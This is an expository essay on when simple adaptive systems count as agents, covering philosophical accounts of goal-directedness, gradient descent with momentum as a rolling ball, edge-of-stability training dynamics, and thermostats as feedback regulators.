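# Where agency begins among simple adaptive systems, and whether it is compatible with mechanistic explanation

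## What it means to ask where agency begins

Agency is the capacity to act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with that capacity. The standard view in philosophy ties action to intention, so that an agent does things because of what it believes and wants. Human beings are the usual example, but biologists, roboticists and philosophers of biology also apply the word to animals without language, single cells, software and sometimes thermostats. They disagree about how simple a system can be before calling it an agent is no longer informative.

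A person walking to the kitchen for a glass of water, a bacterium swimming towards oxygen, a thermostat running a boiler until the room is warm, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley can each be described as heading for an end state. Scientists also assume that each has a mechanism, even if nobody has worked it out yet. Gravity and the slope move the ball, and a far more complicated arrangement of nerves and muscles moves the person. Almost everyone calls the person an agent, but hardly anyone calls the ball one. Having an end state and a mechanism can't explain this difference, because the person and the ball have both.

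### Goals, norms and mechanisms

In the most basic sense, an agent is a system that acts rather than one that is merely acted on. Proposals differ on what else agency requires, but most involve goals. Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to reach a particular end state from different starting points and despite disturbances. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses a well-known version of this idea from Ernest Nagel, who in 1977 called these two properties plasticity and persistence. Nagel's example was the human body, which makes internal adjustments to keep the water content of its blood near 90 per cent.

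Behavioural definitions of goal-directedness have trouble excluding a marble in a bowl, which comes to rest at the base wherever on the side it is released and returns there when nudged. Nagel added a further condition, "orthogonality", to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law. Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure. He also argues that no purely behavioural definition has managed to exclude the marble while picking out one goal for each process and allowing for goals that the system never reaches, as when a salmon swims home to a stream that has dried up.

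The biologist Ernst Mayr instead defined goal-directedness by something inside the system. For him, a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to its endpoint. Because the program exists before the process starts, nothing in the future has to cause anything in the present. Okasha also looks inside the system, but he rejects the idea of a program because genes respond too much to their surroundings to serve as a fixed list of instructions. He would rather look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. If the processes that people call goal-directed share no such state, he thinks it is more likely that people project goals onto nature.

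A goal implies a norm, which is a standard by which a system's behaviour counts as success or failure. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, a paper on how cells manage the moving parts inside them, requires an agent to be distinct from its surroundings, to be the source of its activity, and to have norms or goals of its own. The last requirement is hard for simple systems to meet. For example, a ball that gets stuck halfway down a hill has not failed at anything unless someone decides that it should reach the bottom.

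A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what each does and how they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the greenhouse effect as an example. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, which gives off infrared radiation that certain gases absorb, trapping heat. Some older definitions required a mechanism to perform a function, but the minimal definition that philosophers have since broadly adopted includes mechanisms whether or not they serve an end. Describing a system's mechanism therefore does not by itself show that the system is not an agent. Mechanists have historically opposed such things as souls and vital forces, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

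### Four senses of "agent"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Okasha separates four senses of it, which different disciplines use for different purposes.

In the minimal sense, an agent is anything that does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. In an example Okasha borrows from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a captive rat does something when it moves its paw towards a lever, but not when a scientist moves the paw. On Dretske's account, the difference is whether the immediate cause of the movement lies inside or outside the animal. By this test, dividing cells, beating hearts and many machines are agents. A species that goes extinct is not, because extinction is only what happens to it when its members die.

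Researchers in artificial intelligence use a stricter definition, in which an "intelligent agent" senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. The simplest kind, the reflex agent, responds only to what it currently senses, as a thermostat does. Others learn from experience or plan how to reach a goal. Almost all organisms are intelligent agents in this sense, and so are many of their cells.

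Economists call an agent "rational" if its choices maximise its utility, without meaning this as a claim about its psychology. If someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water, and all their choices are consistent in this way, then they behave as if they were maximising a utility function that we can write down. The same is true of any creature that makes choices, and experimenters have tested rats, pigeons and even insects for this consistency.

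The strongest sense of agency comes from the philosophy of mind, where an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its actions. A bacterium that swims up an oxygen gradient is not an agent in this sense, since its movement is not caused by a belief about where the oxygen is.

The bacterium is therefore an agent in the AI researcher's sense but not in the philosopher of mind's, though the two may agree completely about how it swims. Some arguments over where agency begins are only differences in definition like this one, but others are about more than definitions. Okasha thinks that none of the four senses captures what distinguishes a whole organism from its own heart or cells. He suggests that they leave out autonomy, the property of a system whose parts and processes produce and maintain one another, and so maintain the system.

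### Dennett's three stances

Another approach starts from the person describing the system. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the opponent would use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the electrical input through the circuits to a move, which is possible only in principle. From the design stance, the opponent would assume that the machine works as its makers intended and follow the steps of its program. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining option was the intentional stance, in which the opponent treats the machine as rational and works out the best move given the rules, its goals and the information it has.

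Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned this into a general method. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. The method works on people nearly all the time. It also works to some extent on clams and thermostats, and even on lightning, which an electrician once described to Dennett as always wanting to find the best way to ground but sometimes getting tricked into taking a worse one.

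Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, works even on the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett concedes that if the lectern is an intentional system, "anything at all is." But he replies that the stance doesn't improve our predictions in this case, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

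That reply seems to make agency a by-product of ignorance. An engineer who understands a thermostat can stop talking about its beliefs, and a being that could predict people from physics alone could presumably stop talking about theirs. Dennett imagines Martians who can do this and argues that they would still miss a real pattern. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors without seeing that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Because the pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it, Dennett holds that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success is an objective fact.

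The argument is persuasive for stockbrokers but less so for thermostats. The design stance already captures what differently built thermostats have in common, and it is hard to see what further pattern attributing beliefs to them would reveal.

### A threshold, a scale or a choice

Writers answer the question of where agency begins in three ways. Some look for a threshold that a system must cross, some treat agency as a matter of degree, and some hold that it depends on the observer's choices.

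Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, put a threshold at self-maintenance. They propose testing whether an entity would maintain itself and reproduce if it were moved elsewhere in its normal surroundings. A free-living cell or a hive of honey bees would pass, but a single human gene would not, because nothing copies it away from its position in the genome. Passing the test makes something only a candidate for having goals, and Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of surroundings is somewhat arbitrary.

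Other thresholds are higher. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) denies that behaviour alone can show whether a system is an agent, and looks for internal dynamics that let the system evaluate alternatives, which a thermostat lacks. *Biological Agency: Its Subjective Foundations* reserves the word "agency" for conscious organisms that strive to improve their situation, which excludes both mosquitoes and thermostats. Learning more about how mosquitoes fly would not by itself reconcile thresholds this far apart.

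On the graded view, no sharp line separates agents from other systems. *Mind Everywhere* defines an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and treats intelligence, the capacity to reach a goal by different means, as a matter of degree. Consciousness and problem-solving belong to the highest forms, while persistence and plasticity are enough for the lowest. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) instead measure agency by how many control structures are nested inside a system and how deep the nesting goes. A scale still needs a zero point, however, and if persistence and plasticity are enough to place a system above it, the marble in the bowl seems to count as an agent to some degree.

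*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives an observer-dependent answer. Before judging whether something is an agent, an observer chooses where its boundary runs, which variables count as causes, and what standards apply. The paper calls this set of choices a reference frame, and its main claim is that the choices are arbitrary and the verdict depends on them. In some cases, one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another, for the same system, reveals none.

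Dennett's 1971 paper leans toward this view, since it counts a thing as an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. By 1981 he was discouraging that reading. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of the later essay for people who work on AI safety, tries to keep both positions. It holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer. In line with the graded view, it also quotes Dennett's remark that there is "no magic moment" on the way from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world around it.

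### Too demanding or too permissive

Any answer faces a dilemma about how much to require of an agent. If we require a great deal, agency can start to look like something no mechanism could supply. *What does it mean to be an agent?* argues that the standard causal theory of action leaves out the agent, because agents perform their actions and the theory mentions only causes and effects. Taken far enough, this objection would rule out agency in anything whose workings science had fully explained, including people. Some advocates of biological agency have claimed that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne judge that claim theoretically unsound and find that current biology does not support it.

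Someone with a demanding definition of agency, such as one that requires planning or consciousness, can still hold that some mechanism produces that capacity. Babcock and McShea argue that agency is compatible even with determinism, and they use the idea of control to explain why. But anyone who takes this position must still explain what the agent's mechanism does that a thermostat's does not, and saying that the agent *really* acts does not explain it.

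If agency requires very little, on the other hand, then the lectern, the marble and every pendulum that comes to rest are agents too. This isn't contradictory, but the word "agent" then adds nothing to a description of what the system does. Biologists are also cautious because, as Bourrat and Barron describe, invoking goals can amount to placing a little person inside the system, whose own behaviour then needs explaining. Many biologists therefore distinguish teleology, which is actually having a goal, from teleonomy, which is behaving as if one had a goal, and claim only teleonomy for hearts and bacteria.

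In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) deliberately starts from a permissive view of agency. He assumes that every system he discusses has a complete mechanistic account in principle, and he declines to look for a vital ingredient that would separate agents from ordinary mechanisms. His argument therefore has to "skate very close" to a system that no reasonable definition would count as an agent, which he calls "the right end of the spectrum to start from." He treats agency as a matter of degree, measured by comparing a whole with its parts. He also holds that it depends on which variables one observes and which stay hidden, but denies that this makes it merely subjective.

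### Landscapes

Watson describes such systems in terms shared by physics and optimisation, which can be illustrated with a ball on hilly ground. A landscape is a picture of a system's possible states in which height stands for energy, error or cost. For the ball, the states are the places where it can be. When released, it rolls downhill until it reaches a local minimum, a hollow from which every small step leads up. There may be a much deeper valley beyond the next ridge, but the slope under the ball doesn't lead there. The bottom of the hollow is also an attractor, a state that the system settles into, and the attractor's basin is all the ground from which a ball would end up there.

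The landscape can be abstract. For a system with a thousand parts, each point on the landscape is one arrangement of all thousand, and its height might be the number of parts that conflict with others. A small step changes one part, and a local minimum is an arrangement that no such change improves.

The marble is a difficult case because it has both of the properties Nagel requires. The whole inside of the bowl is one basin, so the marble reaches the same attractor from many starting points and returns to it after a nudge. But if the side of the bowl has a dent, a marble that rolls slowly into it stays there, even if the bottom is near. An animal heading for the bottom could climb out, going up for a while in order to get further down. Watson uses "goal-directed" more strictly than Nagel did, reserving it for systems that can do this because they have some information about which way to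 go.

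## A ball on a slope, gradient descent and momentum

A slow marble that stops in a dent behaves much like gradient descent, the procedure that fits most of today's neural networks to their data. Gradient descent repeatedly changes a state by a small step in the direction that lowers the height of a landscape fastest. For a landscape f over a single number x, each step is

new x = x − η f′(x)

Here f′(x) is the slope at x, and η (eta) is the step size, which sets how far x moves for a given slope. If the ground rises to the right, x moves left. If the ground is level, the slope is zero and x stays where it is. With many variables, each has its own slope, and together these slopes make up the gradient.

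A faster marble would roll straight through the dent, because it has momentum. The heavy-ball method, which the mathematician Boris Polyak proposed in 1964, adds momentum to the calculation. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, write it in two lines, which for a single variable are

new v = βv + f′(x)

new x = x − η × (new v)

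The number v acts as the velocity. It starts at zero, and β (beta), which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets what fraction of it carries over from one step to the next. Setting β to 0 gives plain gradient descent. *Natural gradient descent with momentum* (2026) explains the physics behind the method. The slope now drives the acceleration instead of the velocity, so the moving point can coast across flat ground or out of a hollow, and a damping term keeps it from swinging back and forth forever. Plain gradient descent is more like a ball in thick syrup, which moves only while the slope is pushing it.

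v is the latest slope, plus β times the one before, plus β² times the one before that, and so on. With β at 0.9, a slope from ten steps ago counts for about a third as much as the latest one, and a slope from fifty steps ago for about half of one per cent. On a long, even slope the terms add up to ten times the slope, so the steps grow to ten times their size without momentum.

### A ball that climbs

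Watson starts with a ball that has no momentum. Where it ends up depends only on where it starts and the shape of the ground, and gravity and the slope explain every movement on the way. He sees no reason to speak of agency here. But if an object on the same ground occasionally moves uphill, gravity and the slope can't fully explain its motion, so our description must have left out a variable. That variable may be as ordinary as velocity. If we record only a ball's position and the slope beneath it, we can't explain why it coasts up the far side of a hollow, but we can once we include its velocity.

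Watson calls the variables that the observer chose to record external and the omitted ones internal. Under this division, the ball fits the minimal sense of "agent" in Okasha's list, because its own state helps to cause its movement.

Watson also requires the internal variable to take the ball somewhere better, which here means lower than it would otherwise have got. Merely changing the ball's path isn't enough, since a lump of lead inside the ball would do that and nobody would call it agency. The detour must also suit the particular landscape, because only then do the internal variables hold information about it. This excludes escapes by chance, such as when random shaking of the ground frees a ball from a hollow, because the shaking would be the same whatever the landscape.

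To say that one resting place is better than another, we need an objective function, a measure for judging outcomes. It has to differ from the energy that drives the ball, or the ball could never do better than the nearest hollow. A ball with momentum exchanges height for speed and back again, but we judge it by height alone. Watson raises an objection to his own argument: height may be only the energy of a different system, the ball without momentum, and it is unclear why balls ought to go further downhill. His answer relies on systems with many parts, whose own tendencies supply the standard. A lone ball has no such parts, so we supply the standard ourselves.

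### Two valleys and a ridge

Whether momentum helps depends on the shape of the ground. Suppose a ball needs one unit of energy to climb one unit of height. It starts at rest at height 5, above a valley whose floor is at height 2. Beyond the valley are a ridge of height 3, a second valley with its floor at 0, and a wall too high to climb. The ball loses 1 unit of energy to friction each time it crosses a valley.

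A ball without momentum rolls to the floor of the first valley and stays there, at height 2. A ball with momentum crosses that valley and reaches the ridge with 4 units of energy, 1 more than it needs to get over. It crosses the second valley and rises to height 3 on the far wall. When it has rolled back across the valley, it has only 2 units left, too few to reach the top of the ridge, and it eventually comes to rest at height 0. By climbing 1 unit from the floor of the first valley to the ridge, it ends 2 units lower than the ball without momentum, so it passes Watson's test.

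If the valleys are swapped, so that the first floor is at 0 and the second at 2, the ball with momentum rolls through the deeper valley, clears the ridge with the same 4 units and ends up in the shallower valley at height 2. The ball without momentum stops at 0, so momentum now makes the result worse, although the mechanism hasn't changed.

Extra speed does not reliably help either. In the original landscape, a ball that starts at height 7 reaches the ridge with 6 units of energy, crosses the second valley twice and returns to the ridge with 4, enough to carry it back into the first valley, where it comes to rest at height 2. A ball that starts at height 9 crosses the ridge a third time and comes to rest in the second valley, at height 0. The outcome depends on where the ball runs out of energy, and nothing in its velocity reflects which valley is deeper.

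Watson says that momentum helps if the slope the ball has been following leads, more often than not, to places lower than the hollow it is in. The ball's motion carries a little information about the ground it has crossed, which affects where it goes next. The steadier the slope has been, the larger the bump the ball can get over. But this information specifies only one direction, and it is lost when the ball turns round. Even in a neural network with a billion adjustable numbers, where v is a list of a billion numbers, v gives only one direction. Distinguishing the ridges worth crossing would take a richer internal record of the landscape.

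Results with the heavy-ball method fit this modest assessment. *Towards High-Frequency Tracking and Fast Edge-Aware Optimization* (2023) gives an example in which momentum carries the search over a small bump to the lowest point on the landscape, but notes that this does not always happen. According to research that Andreyev and colleagues review, when the steps are small, plain gradient descent with a suitably larger step size often follows almost the same path as descent with momentum. A system can therefore have an internal variable that affects every step and still gain very little from it.

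### Climbing without a memory

Watson's inference from climbing to a missing variable works for a ball that rolls smoothly. If a point follows the slope continuously, with no momentum, its height can only fall or stay the same. A computer, however, moves in jumps. Take the parabola f(x) = ½cx², where c measures how sharply the ground curves. Its slope at x is cx, so each step of gradient descent gives

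new x = (1 − ηc)x

If ηc is less than 1, x moves steadily towards the bottom. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots but lands closer to the bottom on the other side. Above 2, it lands further from the bottom than it started. With c at 1 and η at 2.5, for instance, x goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25, and the height rises from 0.5 to about 1.1 and then 2.5, and keeps rising for ever. This climb involves no memory, because the next x depends only on the present one.

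An observer who knew only the position and the slope would need the step size, η, to predict the next position. But η stays the same whatever ground the point has crossed, so it can't hold information about the landscape as v does. Climbing can therefore show that a description is incomplete without showing that the system has a changing internal state.

Adding a memory can prevent divergence. On a parabola, the heavy-ball method remains stable until ηc reaches 2(1 + β), which is 3.8 when β is 0.9. When ηc is 3, plain gradient descent moves farther up the sides with each step, while the version with momentum overshoots at first but eventually settles at the bottom.

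A climb that never ends is useless, so Watson could set it aside. Neural networks are a harder case, because their error sometimes rises and later falls below its old level. *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (Cohen, 2026) describes this in a network trained to classify small photographs. The height of its landscape is the training loss, a measure of the network's error on its training examples. Cohen used a step size of 0.02, which on a parabola is stable only up to a curvature of 2/0.02, or 100. The landscape's greatest curvature at the network's current position, which researchers call its sharpness, rose past this limit. The network's state began to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, and the loss went up. On a parabola, the swings would grow without end, but here the sharpness dropped below the limit, the swings shrank and the loss came back down. Over the whole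 run the loss fell, though unevenly.

The explanation is that the curvature of a real landscape varies from place to place. Suppose that the state is a distance x from the centre of its swing. The gradient there is approximately the sum of three terms:

- the gradient at the centre of the swing;
- a term proportional to x, which drives the state back across and causes the swinging;
- ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness.

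Each step goes against the gradient, so the last term moves the state towards places with less curvature, and does so more strongly as the swings widen. High curvature causes swings that then reduce the curvature. In Cohen's account, gradient descent converges because this feedback keeps the curvature small, rather than because it was small to begin with.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) separates the path of gradient descent into a smooth curve and the swings around it, and derives an equation for the smooth curve that closely predicts the long-run course of training in many networks. Along this curve the loss never rises. The state bounces between the walls of a valley whose floor slopes downwards, and the recorded loss is higher than the loss at the floor because the state is usually partway up a wall. Keeping the curvature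 in check can also slow the descent along the floor. The temporary rise in the loss resembles delayed gratification, in which a system moves away from a goal for a time and gets a better result later. But the rise here comes from the bouncing, whereas in the two-valley example the state crosses a ridge to reach somewhere better. The loss would rise and then fall in both cases, so we couldn't tell from its record alone which had happened.

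*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives a two-variable example that makes the role of the missing variable easier to see. In the example, y is the position along a valley and x is the position across it. The valley's walls become steeper as y grows, and its floor slopes gently down towards larger y, with a gradient of size ε (epsilon). The slope in the y direction is ½x² − ε, so y increases while the swings across the valley are small and decreases whenever x² exceeds 2ε. Someone who recorded only y would sometimes see it move back up the valley floor and could rightly infer, with Watson, that a variable was missing. The missing variable is x, which is just another position on the same landscape and holds no record of earlier steps, so recording x as well as y would be enough to explain the movement.

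This behaviour is also common in large models. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the initial training of language models with up to 787 million parameters in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* For most of the training, a slightly larger step size made training diverge on the parabola-like approximation of the landscape but left the real training largely unchanged. The effect disappeared when the step size became small enough, or when each step used too few training examples.

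The number of examples per step also affects whether momentum, an internal variable, loosens or tightens the limit on curvature. In small image-classifying networks, Andreyev and colleagues found that with many examples per step, training settles at a curvature near 2(1 + β)/η, so momentum lets it enter more sharply curved regions. With few examples per step, the gradient is noisy, momentum amplifies the noise, and training settles near 2(1 − β)/η. When β is 0.9, the first curvature is nineteen times the second.

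### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed on the way. Flint applies this definition to the whole system, without dividing its variables into internal and external ones or looking for one part that does the optimizing.

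A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, with the bottom as its target. It will still reach the bottom if someone pushes it or changes its speed on the way down, but not if someone turns it into a cube. Adding a robot to bring the ball to the bottom would let the system cope with more kinds of disturbance, such as a barrier across the slope. On Flint's account, this makes the system with the robot a stronger optimizing system, and the two systems differ in degree.

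His computer example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on the function (x² − 2)², starting at 1 with a step size of 0.001. Flint imagines using a debugger to overwrite the current estimate while the program runs. Most programs would then crash or give a wrong answer, but this one moves downhill from the new number and still arrives at the square root of 2. It has no memory beyond the current estimate, so overwriting that estimate is the same as starting again from somewhere else.

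The program is less robust than Flint suggests, however. He takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but the function has two valleys, at the square root of 2 and its negative, with a ridge between them at 0. If we overwrite the estimate with −1, the program settles in the wrong valley. If we overwrite it with 100, the ground is so steep that the next step lands near −3,900 and the one after that much further away, just as on the parabola. The program recovers only if the new number is between about 0.1 and 15. This is still a broad basin, which is all Flint's definition requires.

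The definition does exclude some systems. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, the balls will probably come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. Flint also uses the definition to answer a puzzle from the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan about a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a bottle, where the molecules have far fewer possible arrangements than they would if they could escape. A definition based only on a small set of outcomes would therefore count the cap as an optimizer. Flint replies that the water merely stays where it is. Its set of target states is no smaller than its basin, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

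A review published with the essay objects that Flint has only redescribed an attractor, a standard idea in dynamical systems theory. It adds that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a disturbance will reach the attractor anyway. Flint acknowledges that the two ideas are very close. If the objection is right, then everything that settles down counts as an optimizing system, including the marble in the bowl that troubled behavioural definitions of goal-directedness. *Defining optimization*, a reference page for researchers on the theoretical foundations of agency, largely embraces this consequence, while noting that the field has no accepted formal definition. It counts attractors as boring optimizers and agents as the more interesting kind.

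That reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain what makes an agent more interesting than a marble. Flint treats agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and he counts a growing tree as an optimizing system but not as an agent. One difference he points to is how easily a system's target can change. A tiny change to a robot's memory could make it push the ball to the top of the hill, but no tiny change to the ball would send it there. The reviewer proposes that agency is optimization plus learning, so an agent must be able to reach its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The two valleys are a small test of this. A ball that starts at height 5 fails because it ends up in the second valley whether or not that valley is the deeper one.

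### Two electrons

*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) requires even less for agency. It defines an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in its later interactions with them. Sorting incoming data into categories is enough to count as modelling. The system needs more than one degree of freedom (an independent way in which its state can vary), some internal structure, and a connection between the information it has received and what it does next.

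An electron has a position and a spin, a quantum property that affects how it behaves in a magnetic field. Barzegar and colleagues say that an electron could categorise its interactions by these two properties and would then count as an agent, as would a pair of electrons. They admit that this is counterintuitive. It is also hard to reconcile with their claim earlier in the paper that elementary particles are not agents because they have no parts. They allow for such shifts by making agency depend on one's perspective. An atom, for example, can qualify when we treat it as a collection of particles, but not when we treat it as a single thing.

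To the objection that their notion is too minimal to capture what people usually mean by agency, they answer that a naturalistic account has to separate agency from intentions and mental states. Richer abilities, such as remembering past patterns or simulating possible futures, can enter at higher levels. They add that their notion does exclude some systems. They criticize the physicist Carlo Rovelli's notion of agency, which covers every interacting physical system, as so thin that one may wonder why anyone would distinguish it from interaction. But the same criticism applies to their electrons. Quantum mechanics already predicts how two electrons will affect each other, and calling the pair an agent changes none of its predictions.

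Another account from physics implies the opposite, that two electrons evolving without outside disturbance can't be an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) requires an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Building the model means copying information from the surroundings, and comparing actions means copying the model to try out each action. But quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. The paper also shows that, even with an unlimited supply of ready-made copies, no purely quantum process could reliably pick out and perform the best action.

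The same definitions classify the ball differently. Adlam and colleagues would not call it an agent, because it has no model of the world and no alternatives to compare. Flint classifies it only as an optimizing system. Watson attributes no agency to a ball without momentum, but a very small amount to a ball with momentum on ground where its speed carries it lower than it would otherwise go. His account adds to the mechanism a comparison with what the ball would have done without its internal variable, although position and velocity already predict the whole path. On the minimalist account, the ball with momentum seems to be an agent on any ground. Its velocity sums up the slopes it has crossed and affects where it goes next, and it is hard to see why that should count for less than an electron's position and spin. Under so broad a definition, the word "agent" no longer distinguishes a bacterium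 from a rolling ball, so the higher levels of the account have to make all such distinctions.

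## The thermostat, and whether a goal set by someone else counts

A ball on a slope has no goal unless an observer supplies one. A thermostat has something closer to a goal of its own, because its dial setting determines the temperature it maintains. But a user chose that setting, and engineers designed the device to respond to it.

### Measure, compare, switch

A simple room thermostat repeatedly measures the air temperature, compares it with the set point (the temperature on the dial), and switches the heating on or off. It usually has two switching temperatures close together, so that the heating doesn't flick on and off constantly. For example, the heating might come on when the room cools to 19 °C and go off when it warms to 20 °C. Heat then leaks out through the walls until the room cools to 19 °C again, and the cycle repeats.

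A heated room without a thermostat is more like the ball. If the boiler runs all the time, the room warms until it loses heat as fast as the boiler supplies it. If someone briefly opens a window, the room later returns to that temperature, much as a ball returns to the bottom of a valley. But the resting temperature depends on the weather. If the boiler can keep the room 25 degrees warmer than the air outside, the room settles at 32 °C when it is 7 °C outside and at 22 °C when it is −3 °C. With a thermostat, the room stays between 19 and 20 °C on both days, because the boiler runs about half the time on the milder day and nine-tenths of the time on the colder one. The thermostat fails to hold this range only when it is below −6 °C outside, which is too cold for this boiler, or when it is too warm for heating to help.

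The two systems also differ in what moves them. The slope under a ball both directs and pushes it. In a thermostat, a small difference in temperature only operates a switch, and the boiler supplies the energy. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early survey of research on feedback, makes the same point about all such circuits, saying that information travels around them and the energy is immaterial. Because the signal is separate from the power, turning the dial changes the resting temperature with hardly any effort, whereas moving the bottom of a valley takes a lot of digging. Flint pointed to an easily changed target as one difference between a robot and a ball, and in this respect the thermostat resembles the robot.

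### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed that purpose in its most useful sense is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to close the gap between how things are and a target.

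Feedback is negative when the error (the distance from the goal) produces a change that reduces the error, and positive when the change adds to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues' main example of a purposeful machine is a torpedo that seeks its target. They deny that every machine has purposes in this sense. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its hands are not heading for any final position, and someone can fire a gun at random. In their account of how feedback goes wrong, a machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, correct too hard, overshoot further the other way and eventually miss altogether. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, overcorrect in much the same way when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, and spill it. Gradient descent with too large a step also diverges because its corrections overshoot.

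A marble in a bowl could pass for a feedback system, since gravity pulls it back harder the further it is from the bottom. Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude it before they consider feedback, because they require purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. They class an object as passive if it only controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does with the wind. A thermostat on a wall controls the boiler's energy in the same way, so it can count as purposeful only if the boiler is treated as part of it.

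A classic objection to any talk of purpose in nature is that it makes the future cause the present. Rosenblueth and colleagues reply that purpose, as they define it, does not require this. The behaviour depends on the error at each moment, and a system controlled by its error can be fully deterministic. The boiler switches on at five o'clock because the room is colder at five than the dial setting, not because the room will be warm at six.

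This answers the objection about time, but it leaves open what makes one temperature the goal. Suppose a thermostat with a faulty sensor holds the room at 23 °C when the dial is set to 20. Its feedback works, and judged by its behaviour alone, its goal is 23 °C. The owner would say that it is failing to reach 20 °C. The feedback loop determines the room's temperature, but the owner supplies the standard by which 23 °C is a failure. Rosenblueth and colleagues partly concede this when they define the error by reference to the final state "interpreted as the purpose."

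### Does the thermostat contain a model of the room?

If the thermostat only compares two numbers, it is tempting to say that it represents nothing about the room. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, seem to have proved the opposite. They consider a system in some state S, a regulator that takes some action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. In the simplest case, S is the weather, R is what the heating does, and Z is how the room feels. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

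H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero.

Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild. Heating makes the room comfortable on cold days and stuffy on mild ones. Without heating, the room is chilly on cold days and comfortable on mild ones. If a regulator never heats on mild days and tosses a coin to decide whether to heat on cold ones, the room is comfortable three-quarters of the time and chilly the rest, so the entropy of the room's condition is about 0.81 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

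The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes takes different actions in the same state of the system, and those actions lead to different outcomes, then shifting probability towards the more common outcome makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lowers its entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions in this way. It may still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, but the simplest optimal regulator doesn't, because the randomness has no benefit. Instead, it follows a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

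That is a weak sense of "model". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that h can assign the same action to every state, and it would be odd to call a regulator that always does the same thing a model of anything. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a useful result either, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F does very well by this measure. Conant and Ashby allow that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2023) argues that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper are badly misleading. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator is equivalent to one that works out the state of the system and then chooses its action, but they don't show that any regulator does this internally.

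The theorem may also not cover thermostats. Its rule takes the state of the system as input, but an ordinary thermostat senses the outcome. In the discussion that follows *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway argues that the theorem therefore excludes thermostats and every other device that measures what it controls. Others reply that we can divide time into steps, so that the temperature at one step affects the switch at the next. Kennaway objects that a thermostat has no time steps.

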